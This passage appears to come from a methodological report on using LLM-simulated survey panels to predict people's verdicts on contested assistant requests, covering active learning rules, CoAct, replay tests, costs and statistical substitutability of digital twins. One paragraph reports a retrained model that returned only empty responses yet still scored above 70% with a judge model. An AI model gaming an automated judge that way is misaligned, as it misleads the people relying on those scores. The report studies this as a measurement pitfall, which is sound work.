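*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a way to test whether a simulator keeps up with changes in people's answers. The test uses annual surveys of security professionals from 2017 to 2025 and includes an old model, GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in 2021. If simulated answers match the real ones well up to 2021 and worse afterwards, the model probably relied on its training data. If the simulated answers hardly change from year to year while people's answers shift, the model is insensitive to time. Developers can run the same comparison on any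 question a survey has repeated.

For contested requests, the developer can keep a fixed set of cases and put them to new people at regular intervals. Twenty cases with 30 people each would take another 600 judgments per round. If p(1 − p) averages 0.18, as before, the difference in average approval between two rounds has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a change of 5 points would stand out from sampling noise. For a single case, the standard error is about 11 points, so only a change of more than 20 points would stand out. Fixed checks are therefore better at detecting a general drift in opinion than at identifying the case where it has changed. After a major event, the developer should recheck the affected topic without waiting for the next round.

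The fixed cases have to stay out of the simulator's prompts and training data. Otherwise the simulator may reproduce the recorded answers to those cases while getting worse on other cases.

### What to do with a confirmed error

If a case still looks like an error after the follow-up, the developer has reason to look for others like it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that simulated respondents' answers are too strongly correlated across questions, so a mistake on one case may well come with mistakes on related ones. The developer can search the accepted cases for similar topics, users and considerations. A language model can also suggest variations, as in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), which extrapolates from known confident errors to unseen ones.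 For example, if the simulator predicted that people would approve of an assistant reporting a tenant to a landlord, but people object, then cases about reporting employees and students are worth checking, even if they share little wording with the original.

Meanwhile, the developer should stop accepting simulated verdicts in that region, whatever their confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest withholding a model's predictions when a new case falls into a group where people have already found confident errors. To decide whether to accept simulated verdicts there again, the developer can apply the calibration test from *Trust or Escalate* to new random cases from the region. At the 10% settings used earlier, the region passes after 22 cases with no errors, or 38 with one. With ten people per case, that takes 220 or 380 judgments, so for a small region it may be cheaper to have people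 judge every case.

The developer should also reopen the verdicts it has already accepted there, marking them as provisional, sending the most consequential ones to the panel first, and recalculating any averages that used them. To do this, the developer needs a record of whether each label came from people or the simulator, which version of the simulator produced it, and which decisions relied on it. Without that record, a wrong verdict could keep affecting the AI system's defaults long after the audit had exposed it.

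## Using human answers to improve the simulator

People's verdicts on one case can also improve the simulator's predictions on others. If the human panel objects to an assistant reporting a tenant to a landlord, a simulator retrained on that verdict may do better on cases about reporting employees. In active learning, the developer chooses which cases people will label, trains the model on the answers, and then chooses again. To choose, the developer uses an acquisition rule, a formula that ranks unlabelled cases by how much a human label is expected to improve the model.

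### Teaching the simulator and measuring opinion

Asking people about a case can help measure public opinion without improving the simulator. Suppose thousands of users send similar requests about abortion, the panel has already judged dozens of similar cases, and several different simulators all predict an even split. A developer who plans to publish the verdict share has good reason to ask 100 people, but a result of 51% would do almost nothing to improve the simulator.

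A case can also help improve the simulator when nobody needs its verdict share. Suppose the panel has judged one request to see the location of a partner's phone and another to see the location of an eight-year-old daughter's phone. The developer then invents a third case about a 17-year-old son's phone. No user has sent this request, but the panel's answer would help the simulator predict verdicts on all requests to monitor teenagers.

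To choose cases that will improve the simulator, researchers have to predict what each human answer will imply about other cases. This is much harder than predicting the simulator's error on the case itself, which is the basis for choosing cases when the goal is valid estimates.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers developed many acquisition rules for sorting items into categories, and recent work on language models applies them to people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each response a hidden score r and assumes that

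P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning if the scores differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, since adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The developer fits the model by finding the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. If the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, the fitting is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The same model can handle a yes-or-no verdict if we treat it as a comparison with a fixed standard of acceptability.

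A panel that splits 54 to 46 implies a score difference of ln(54/46), or about 0.16. The difference is the same whether everyone finds the two responses about equally good or two camps strongly disagree. Either way, more answers will not make it larger.

### Five acquisition rules

Let p be the predicted share of people who would accept a response, averaged over several simulators.

- Entropy picks the case with the highest H(p).
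- Margin picks the case with the smallest |p − 0.5|, or the smallest score difference.
- Expected information gain picks the case with the highest value of H(average p) − average H(p), which is the disagreement between simulators.
- Optimal design describes each case by a list of features z and computes M = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ over the answers collected so far. One version picks the case with the highest zᵀM⁻¹z, which is the variance of its predicted score. D-optimal design picks the case that most increases the determinant of M.
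- Diversity picks the case farthest from any that people have already judged.

Suppose two simulators make predictions for four invented cases, and the model behind the optimal-design score learns a separate weight for each topic. The score then reduces to 1/(n × p(1 − p)), where n is the number of earlier answers on the topic.

| Case | Predicted approval | Earlier answers on the topic | Distance to nearest judged case |
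|---|---|---|---|
| A, a familiar tie | 0.50 and 0.50 | 100 | 0.1 |
| B, simulators disagree | 0.20 and 0.70 | 20 | 0.3 |
| C, a rare topic | 0.85 and 0.90 | 4 | 0.5 |
| D, an oddly worded request | 0.97 and 0.97 | 40 | 0.9 |

The rules give these scores, with ranks in brackets:

| Case | Entropy | Margin | Information gain | Optimal design | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 (1) | 0.00 (1) | 0 (3) | 0.04 (4) | 0.1 (4) |
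| B | 0.99 (2) | 0.05 (2) | 0.19 (1) | 0.20 (3) | 0.3 (3) |
| C | 0.54 (3) | 0.38 (3) | 0.004 (2) | 2.29 (1) | 0.5 (2) |
| D | 0.19 (4) | 0.47 (4) | 0 (3) | 0.86 (2) | 0.9 (1) |

Entropy and margin don't distinguish a split among panelists from something the simulator could learn, so they send case A to people first. With only two possible verdicts, they always rank cases in the same order. Information gain is zero for case A because both simulators already predict the tie. Information gain loses this advantage if each simulator gives only a yes or no, for the reason explained earlier.

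Optimal design and diversity don't target ties either, but they have other weaknesses. The variance rule tends to pick cases with lopsided predictions, and diversity here picks case D, where nearly everyone would say yes. D-optimal design also picks C, because with one weight per topic it picks the topic with the fewest answers.

Some evidence favors information gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested information gain, disagreement and entropy with five ways of learning a reward. Information gain was the only one that matched or beat random selection for all five. But the paper's own method is meant for learning one annotator's preferences, so it doesn't have to deal with a divided panel.

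### Combining human labels with the model's own

Acquisition rules normally leave the unselected cases out of training. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, use them too, with labels that the model makes itself. Each round of CoAct works as follows:

1. The model answers each question eight times. The consistency of an answer is the fraction of the eight attempts that reached it.
2. The most consistent response becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the least consistent becomes the rejected one.
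3. A threshold on the preferred response's consistency divides the pairs into uncertain and confident ones. A threshold of four or five out of eight worked best.
4. An outside judge, the "oracle", checks 300 pairs. Some are the least consistent of the uncertain pairs. The others are confident pairs whose questions are least like those the model has already answered correctly.
5. The judge confirms each pair or reverses it.
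6. The model writes new questions similar to confident ones that the judge confirmed, and labels them by the same consistency method.
7. The model trains on the checked pairs together with the remaining confident ones.

After four rounds, accuracy was as follows. The rival rules used the same number of checked pairs but no self-labelled ones.

| Model and task | Before training | Random choice | Best rival rule | CoAct |
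|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, competition mathematics | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

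CoAct scored highest every time, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. The paper's text reports a lead of 4 to 8 points, but its table doesn't support that. Much of the advantage came from adding self-labelled and newly written questions. On school mathematics with Llama, CoAct's selection alone reached 36.4%, only 1.8 points better than random choice, and adding those questions brought another 7.2 points. On physics, however, selection accounted for more than half of the gain over random choice.

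The search for confident mistakes also worked well. In the last round with Llama, 83% to 87% of the confident pairs it picked were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when picking the least consistent of the confident pairs.

This experiment used GPT-5 as the oracle instead of people. GPT-5 saw the correct answers, although it did about as well without them. The tasks also had right answers, and consistency correlated strongly with correctness (0.78 to 0.98). On moral questions, repeated samples tend to give the same verdict even when people are divided, so consistency would be a poor reason to accept a label.

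Xu and colleagues also prove a result about when model-made labels help. If N_o oracle labels are all correct and N_ai model labels are each wrong with probability ε, training on both reduces the model's shortfall from the best possible performance by a factor of at least

√(1 + N_ai(1 − 2ε)²/N_o).

With 300 oracle labels and 3,000 model labels, the factor is 2.1 if 20% of the model labels are wrong, and still 1.2 if 40% are. But this result requires errors to be equally likely in either direction, and simulators often err in the same direction on many cases. If 300 human answers are unbiased and 3,000 simulated answers overstate approval by 5 points, a model trained on all of them with equal weight will overstate approval by about 4.5 points. Adding more simulated answers increases the error.

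### Evidence that random choice does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in a setting close to how developers train assistants. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a selection rule picks pairs of them, a judge model picks the better response in each pair, and the first model trains on those choices. Their active rule first took the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward, which is the opposite of the margin rule above. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and data on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

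They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before this training. On harmlessness, the averages over three runs were:

| Judge | Llama 3.2 3B: random | Llama 3.2 3B: active | Qwen3 1.7B: random | Qwen3 1.7B: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak judge | 73.7% | 96.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Beaver, a safety judge | 86.3% | 87.5% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
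| Skywork, a strong judge | 77.1% | 72.7% | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |

On harmlessness, active selection beat random choice by a wide margin only where the results of random choice varied greatly between runs. This happened for Llama with DeBERTa, and for a third model, Gemma 2B, with both DeBERTa (97.4% against 78.9%) and Beaver (75.9% against 54.9%). With GPT-5-mini, random choice did clearly better. Active selection also had no advantage after scaling up to a 7-billion-parameter model and the full GPT-5.

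Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse. When Gemma 2B was trained with the Beaver judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but did not fall with active selection. In one such collapse, the model returned only empty responses, yet its win rate under the judge was still above 70%. A developer who scores a retrained simulator with another model could miss this kind of failure, so the score should come from people.

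Each cycle of active selection took 181 seconds instead of 9. That matters less when the labels come from a human panel, because three minutes of computing is little compared with ten people's time. The lack of improvement is a bigger problem, but Oh and colleagues tried only one active rule. Its first step uses entropy, so the experiment provides little evidence about information gain.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used human labels and tested more rules: entropy, a form of information gain called BALD, and two diversity methods, Core-Set and BADGE. They trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in comments on German parties' TikTok accounts. Each run started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They repeated everything with four base language models and ten random seeds, using labels from crowd workers,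 GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5.

No rule reliably beat random choice. Over the ten rounds, every rule's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, stayed within 0.04 of random choice's. Entropy came closest to doing better. With human labels, it averaged 0.658, against 0.647 for random choice, and finished ahead with all four base models, by between 0.002 and 0.026. With GPT-5.2's labels, it finished ahead with two models, level with one and behind with one.

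The pool of comments may explain part of this. A language model had already cut 278,000 comments down to roughly 26,000 about immigration, and the researchers had then enriched the sample with likely hostile ones. Acquisition rules help less when nearly every item is relevant. A developer's batch of contested requests is also a filtered pool, so the same could well happen there.

Classifiers trained on nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, for three of the four base models. But the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for human labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's labels. A simulator retrained on simulated verdicts could likewise become more accurate on average while referring fewer of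 its mistakes to people.

### Where careful selection did help

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, get better results with a rule that combines margin and optimal design. They compute a confidence interval for each score difference and pick the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated score difference|.

The value is positive only while the interval includes zero, when the preferred response is still in doubt. An interval that excludes zero needs no more answers, however wide it is or however close to zero it lies. In a theoretical example with d unrelated comparisons, all easy except one with a small score difference ε, the usual optimal-design rule needs roughly d/ε² answers because it keeps collecting them for every comparison. The paper's rule needs roughly d + 1/ε². With ten comparisons and ε = 0.1, the totals are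 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They tested the rule on human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging 50 runs. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the margin rule started slowly and caught up. When the trained models chose the best of eight responses, two judge models also preferred the new rule's choices to those of all five alternatives on average, though some differences were within the margin of error.

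Several differences could explain why active selection worked for Zhao and Jun but not for Oh and colleagues. Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear score on top of it, so their formula for uncertainty closely matched what the model was learning. Oh and colleagues changed the language model itself, which makes such estimates much less reliable. Zhao and Jun also chose from a fixed pool and measured how well the model predicted preferences, whereas Oh and colleagues chose among responses the model generated as it trained and measured the quality of its later responses. A developer who trains a small layer on top of a fixed language model is closer to Zhao and Jun's setting, and so has more reason to try active selection.

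But this rule works poorly when the public is divided. It rests on the assumption that no pair is an exact tie, and for a true tie the interval would usually keep including zero. By the rule's formula, identifying the majority in a 54–46 split takes about 31 times as many answers as in a 73–27 split. Collecting that many might be worthwhile to find the majority on an important case, but it is a bad way to train a simulator that had already predicted a close vote.

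Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that active learning assumes people's preferences are stable, their answers contain little noise, and the model can represent what they think. Moral judgments may violate all three assumptions. In the paper's simulations, active learning still worked when the violations were small, so they advise caution but don't reject the method.

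Overall, the evidence favours choosing a first batch of contested requests at random by default. If the developer has several simulators that predict verdict shares, it seems reasonable to try sending the human panel some additional cases where the simulators disagree most.

### Choosing whom to ask

The same calculation can help choose which people to ask, as well as which cases to ask about. Suppose two simulators predict that 94% and 96% of the majority will approve of a response, but that 30% and 80% of a religious minority will. The expected information gain from one answer is 0.002 bits if it comes from the majority and 0.19 bits if it comes from the minority. The developer therefore learns far more by recruiting members of the minority for this case, but then has to give their answers less weight when estimating the overall verdict share.

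Some research on preference learning also chooses annotators by expertise, which makes sense when some people are better at finding a correct answer. But on a contested request, choosing people whose answers fit the model's predictions would remove the disagreement the panel is meant to record. The developer should therefore choose the groups it knows least about, and pick people at random within each group.

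Another decision is what to ask each person in order to build a good digital twin. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026), a new person starts as a weighted mixture of 2,058 personas from *Twin-2K-500*. GPT-5-mini predicts in advance how likely each persona is to give each answer to each question. After every real answer, the method updates the weights by

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the persona gives this answer.

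If two personas start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 80% and 20% to a "yes", one yes changes their weights to 80% and 20%. A second yes to a similar question changes them to 94% and 6%. The adaptive method then selects the question that should most reduce the expected entropy of the target answers.

The researchers tested this on a worldwide survey of values, predicting 17,692 people's answers to five questions from their answers to up to 86 others. The table gives the log loss, which is lower for better predictions and would be 1.386 if four options were given equal probability. For the fixed list, the researchers used the same personas but asked everyone the same questions.

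| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 0.998 |
| Adaptive questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Fixed list | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.998 |

Adaptive questions gave the best predictions at first, but the fixed list had overtaken them by 15 questions. Twenty well-chosen questions also gave better predictions than all 86. The personas are the likely cause. With artificial people who did behave like one of the personas, adaptive questions stayed ahead of the fixed list until the questions ran out. Real people may match none of the personas, but two yeses in the example above would still put 94% of the weight on one persona, and later questions would only refine that mistake.

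The gains are also modest, and the method needed answers from more than 70,000 other people to set the starting weights. For a panel of 300, a fixed list of about 20 background questions looks better because it is simpler and makes panel members' answers directly comparable.

### Retraining on the answers

The developer should train the simulator on verdict shares instead of majority labels. If a share y of the panel accepts a response and the simulator predicts f, the usual training loss is

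−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f).

This loss is lowest when f = y, so a 54–46 split trains the simulator to predict 54%. If the developer replaces the split with the majority answer, y becomes 1 and training pushes the prediction towards 100%. Adding up the loss over individual answers has the same effect as using the share, and also gives more weight to a case judged by 30 people than to one judged by six.

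Selective labelling can also distort what the simulator learns. If the panel judges 50 of 200 doubtful cases and 50 of 800 confident ones, doubtful cases make up half of the training data but only a fifth of the batch. Weighting each case by one divided by its selection probability, as for corrected averages, restores the right proportions. It also makes training noisier, as though there were about 74 cases instead of 100. Weighting matters most when the model is too simple to fit both kinds of case well. With a more flexible model, a developer might limit the largest weights.

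Even with weights, Zhao and Jun's formal guarantee doesn't hold for answers collected adaptively, where earlier answers influence which questions come next. The theoretical version of their method therefore requires a fresh set of answers to the same pairs before fitting the final model. That doubles much of the cost, so in practice most developers will need to check the model on separate cases instead.

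These held-out cases should be a random sample. Like the fixed cases for tracking opinion, they should stay out of the simulator's training data and prompts. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) notes that reusing training cases for the correction breaks the guarantees of prediction-powered inference, because the correction would then be too small.

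The developer has to recalibrate the referral threshold after each retraining, since a confidence of 0.90 may no longer correspond to the same error rate. The developer can reuse the same calibration cases if they weren't used to train the simulator or choose between versions. But each new threshold adds another chance that the true error rate exceeds the tolerated rate. To keep the total chance at 10% over five retrainings, the developer can allow 2% for each. With a tolerated error rate of 10%, a threshold then needs at least 38 accepted cases without a mistake, compared with 22 for a single threshold allowed the full 10% chance.

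Finally, the developer needs a rule for when to stop collecting human answers to teach the simulator. Suppose the change in error after retraining has a standard deviation of 6 points across 60 held-out cases. The average change then has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so an improvement of less than 1.5 points could easily be noise. A sensible rule would be to stop after two rounds without a clear improvement and spend the remaining budget on measuring opinion. The developer should set the rule in advance, because it is tempting to try one more round.

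### Dividing answers between fine-tuning and correction

A developer can't use the same human answer both to fine-tune the simulator and to correct its estimates, so the budget has to be split between the two. Krsteski and colleagues studied this trade-off with a US survey of people's diets and two Pew questions. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major decisions. They used GPT-4o mini and three smaller open models, with 100 human answers for the correction. The table gives averages over the three questions. Bias is the error in the estimated mean as a percentage of the true mean. The last column is the gain in precision over using the human answers alone, expressed as extra human answers.

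| How they produced the simulated answers | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona written from past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

The correction removes most of the bias, largely by giving the simulated answers little weight. The best weight averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With a weight of 1, the corrected estimates were 32% to 43% less efficient than human answers alone. The largest gain on any question was 14%, on diet, and no method gained more than 3% on the Supreme Court question. Contested requests are probably more like the Supreme Court question.

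Krsteski and colleagues then tested different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers on the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. Using 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction gave the lowest bias. Precision was highest with the reverse split, but that result was very uncertain. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, and expect the best split to vary with the data and the budget. Nobody has run the same test on opinions about contested requests.

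Shifting the fine-tuned model's answers to match the corrected overall average reduced bias in six of seven subgroups but increased it among women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. A developer who reports results by group should therefore correct and check each group separately.

In the running example, an 80–20 split would leave 1,200 judgments for teaching the simulator, enough for ten people on each of 120 cases. That seems a sensible starting point if the goal is an accurate average. But correcting the average doesn't fix the individual verdicts on cases that nobody judged, so a developer who needs a default for each of the 1,000 cases has good reason to use more than 20% of the judgments for teaching, as long as the simulator improves on the held-out cases. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the available answers for fine-tuning when the goal is the best possible simulator for later questions.

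## Testing whether the loop saves human effort

Every part of the loop costs money, so a developer needs to know whether it works better than spending the same money on people. The answer depends on the cases and the simulator, and testing this requires a set of cases that many people have already judged.

### Replaying a panel's verdicts

Suppose 100 people have judged each of several hundred cases. In a replay test, the developer hides the panel's verdicts and runs the loop as if nobody had asked for them yet.

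1. Fix the simulator, the referral rule, the budget and the scoring before looking at any results.
2. Put half of the people, chosen at random, into an answer key that the loop never uses.
3. Run the loop. Whenever it requests n people for a case, reveal n randomly chosen verdicts from the other half.
4. When the budget runs out, record the loop's verdict share and majority for every case, including those it never referred.
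5. Compare these with the answer key, then repeat with new random draws.

Without the split in step 2, the loop would be scored against the same verdicts it had requested. If it requested all 100 verdicts on a case, its measured error would be zero, even though 100 verdicts have a standard error of up to 5 points. The answer key also has sampling error, about 7 points when 50 people divide evenly, so a loop with a typical error of 10 points would appear to be off by about 12. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the key's sampling variance from each method's mean squared error.

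The test also needs many cases. If two methods give different majorities on a fifth of the cases, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 200 cases and 1.4 with 1,000. *CoVal* has enough prompts, but no more than about 20 people judged each one. That many judgments may be enough to compare average errors, but not to identify the worst cases.

With a published archive, the simulator may also have seen the results in training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before the human answers existed. They built one simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, and had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 questions that were new in 2026. A developer can likewise register predictions before a new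 panel starts, but must then ask the whole panel about every case once.

Neither version tests how referral affects the human panel. The people in the archive judged a mix of easy and hard cases, but a referral rule sends people mostly hard ones, which may tire them sooner or change how they answer.

### Counting every cost

The share of cases referred to people is easy to report, but it leaves out much of the human work. Suppose the developer builds 200 digital twins from two-hour interviews like those Park and colleagues used. At $12 an hour, the interviews cost $4,800, which would buy 12,000 judgments at 40 cents each, twice the panel budget in the running example. If the twins stay accurate for ten batches, the developer should add $480 to the cost of each batch.

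| Human work for one batch | Cost in judgments |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the cost of building the twins | 1,200 |
| Calibration: 40 random cases, 30 people each | 1,200 |
| Audit: 60 confident cases, ten people each | 600 |
| Referral: 100 doubtful cases, 30 people each | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,000 |

The developer could truthfully say that the loop referred only 10% of cases, even though it cost as much as asking six people about every case. Some of the work serves two purposes. For example, the calibration cases come from the batch, so their human verdicts are also used as labels. But the table leaves out staff time, and 40 hours of engineering at $60 an hour would cost as much as paying the panel for all 6,000 judgments.

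The price of a judgment also affects the result. The Pew Research Center pays its panel members an average of $11 per survey, which would be 55 cents per judgment for a session of 20 cases, not counting recruitment costs. Panel members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so the limit with a panel like that may be people's availability rather than money.

### Rivals at equal cost

The table compares the loop with four alternatives in an invented replay of 1,000 cases. Each method has a budget of 6,000 judgments, which includes a share of building the twins if the method uses the simulator. The public splits 60–40 on half of the cases and 80–20 on the other half. The simulator predicts the wrong majority on 20% of each kind, and half of the 100 cases the loop refers are ones the simulator got wrong.

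| Method | Cases with a human verdict as label | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 0 | 200 |
| People alone, six per case | 1,000 | 188 |
| Random referral, 30 people per case | 160 | 179 |
| The loop, 30 people per case | 140 | 152 |
| Ideal allocator, 30 people per case | 160 | 51 |

Simulation alone uses only 1,200 judgments here, but using the rest on more simulated panelists would not correct its errors. Human panels alone do hardly better because six people often misidentify the majority view on a close case.

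Random referral uses the same simulator but picks the cases at random, so the difference between its results and the loop's shows what the doubt score adds. This comparison is easy to leave out, but acquisition rules have often failed to beat random choice. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came from asking people half of the questions, regardless of how those questions were chosen. If only 30 of the loop's 100 referrals were simulator errors, the loop would end up with about 172 wrong majorities, barely fewer than random referral.

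The ideal allocator uses the hidden verdicts to refer only the cases where the simulator is wrong. No real rule can do this, but it shows the largest possible improvement over random referral. Here the loop achieves about a fifth of that improvement (27 of 128 cases), so a better doubt score would help more than a cheaper panel.

The developer should also include a simple predictor that doesn't use a language model. Chen and colleagues did this for both their US and international surveys. One of their baselines was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the US questions, the best any model did was tie with this table. On the international questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

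These baselines used past human answers to the same questions, which a developer facing a new kind of request doesn't have. The closest equivalent is a regression trained on the human panel's verdicts on earlier cases. If that regression does as well as the simulated panel, the developer doesn't need to pay for the twins.

### Scoring more than the average

A loop that is off by 5 points on each of 1,000 cases has the same average error as one that is right on 900 and off by 50 points on the other 100. The first would rarely give a wrong default, while the second could give up to 100. A developer should therefore report the share of correct majorities, the typical error in verdict shares, and the proportion of cases with an error above a limit such as 20 points.

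The gap on the worst case is less reliable. With 200 cases and 50 people per case in the answer key, chance alone would make that gap about 20 points even for a perfect simulator. Before calling a case a failure, the developer should check it with people who weren't in the key.

Each score also needs to be calculated for subgroups, along with the gaps between them. Smith reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate these gaps. Small groups give noisy answers, so it helps to know how well people would score. Bafna and colleagues measured this by splitting their 2026 respondents into random halves and checking how well one half's results predicted the other's. The table gives rank correlations across the 22 questions.

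| Questions ranked by | One half of the people against the other | Simulated respondents against people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The simulator did badly on both variance and ideology, but for different reasons. People's answers give a very stable ranking by variance, so nearly all of the shortfall on variance is the simulator's error. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these questions, so even a perfect simulator would have scored poorly on the gap between them.

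The variance result weakens the case for a loop that relies on the simulator to find cases that divide people. Training the model on answers from an earlier wave of the survey raised the correlation to about 0.44, still less than half of what people achieved.

### Why resemblance to people does not imply savings

Twins can reproduce a human average without reducing the number of people a developer has to ask. Wang and colleagues use the term statistical substitutability for how much twins reduce that number. Suppose a study of N₀ people estimates a quantity. The twins can substitute for some of those people if responses from a smaller number, n, combined with the twins' predictions, give a valid estimate that is at least as precise. The number of people needed then falls by a fraction 1 − n/N₀. The same twins may be able to substitute for people in estimating one quantity but not another.

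They reconstructed 12 experiments from *Twin-2K-500* and used the twins' published predictions. Each experiment compared two groups of people who saw different versions of a task. The table shows four of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations. The correlation measures whether people who answered above the average for their version had twins who did too.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation | Largest possible saving |
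|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

In the framing experiment, the twins' effect was close to the human one, but their answers gave almost no information about who would answer differently from the average. On proportion dominance, where people respond to the proportion helped rather than the number, the twins' effect went in the wrong direction, but their answers were the most informative about individuals. The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028.

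In a replay, Wang and colleagues then hid between 10% and 75% of the human answers and checked whether the twins could make up the lost precision. At the studies' actual sizes, the twins failed in all 500 repetitions, even with only 10% of the answers hidden. Replacing a tenth of the people requires a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.10), and the highest correlation was 0.26.

In a smaller design, with 114 people out of a planned 128, the proportion-dominance twins did pass in 17.8% of repetitions. The correlation needed to pass was still higher than the one in the full data, so these passes came from samples that overstated the correlation by chance. A developer who runs one small pilot could find an apparent saving in the same way.

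Many of these tasks have little to do with the personal details in the twins' prompts, so Wang and colleagues added a study where the connection is obvious. In it, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. Six language models predicted the same participants' answers. Compared with the human results, GPT-5.4 had an average error of 23.3 points and GPT-4.1-mini had 44.8, but GPT-5.4's correlation with individuals was only slightly higher, at 0.222 compared with 0.190.

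The largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%, and that required using all the human answers to choose the weight on the predictions. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from a smaller sample, the simulated answers often made the result less precise. Human answers did much more to correct the models' averages. When the researchers applied the models to a different group of people, 500 answers from the original participants reduced the average gap between GPT-5.4's results and the original results from 26.5 points to 3.7. Nobody had asked the new group these questions, so the smaller gap shows agreement with the earlier study, not accuracy for the new group.

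### What a correlation is worth

The formula for rectification difficulty also shows how many people a corrected estimate is worth. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in human answers (ρ² in that formula), then

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²).

With 60 people on a case and R² = 0.10, the estimate is as precise as one from 60/0.90 ≈ 67 people, an 11% larger effective sample. With R² = 0.40, it is as precise as one from 60/0.60 = 100 people, a 67% larger effective sample. Equivalently, the same precision takes 10% fewer people in the first example and 40% fewer in the second. A reported "67% gain" and a reported "40% saving" may therefore describe the same result.

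The formula assumes a practically unlimited supply of simulated answers. When n people are surveyed and only N simulated answers from other people's twins are available, Wang and colleagues replace R² with R²/(1 + n/N). With 60 people and 200 twins, an R² of 0.10 falls to 0.077, and the 60 people give the same precision as 65 people would without simulated answers.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured the gains for 83 outcomes, 37 of them opinions and related measures from the General Social Survey and 46 from a national health survey. They predicted each outcome from characteristics such as age, education, occupation and income, applied the predictions to more than three million census-survey records, and corrected the averages with prediction-powered inference. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating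 a population average.

| Source of the predictions | Health outcomes | Opinion outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Conventional model trained on part of the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

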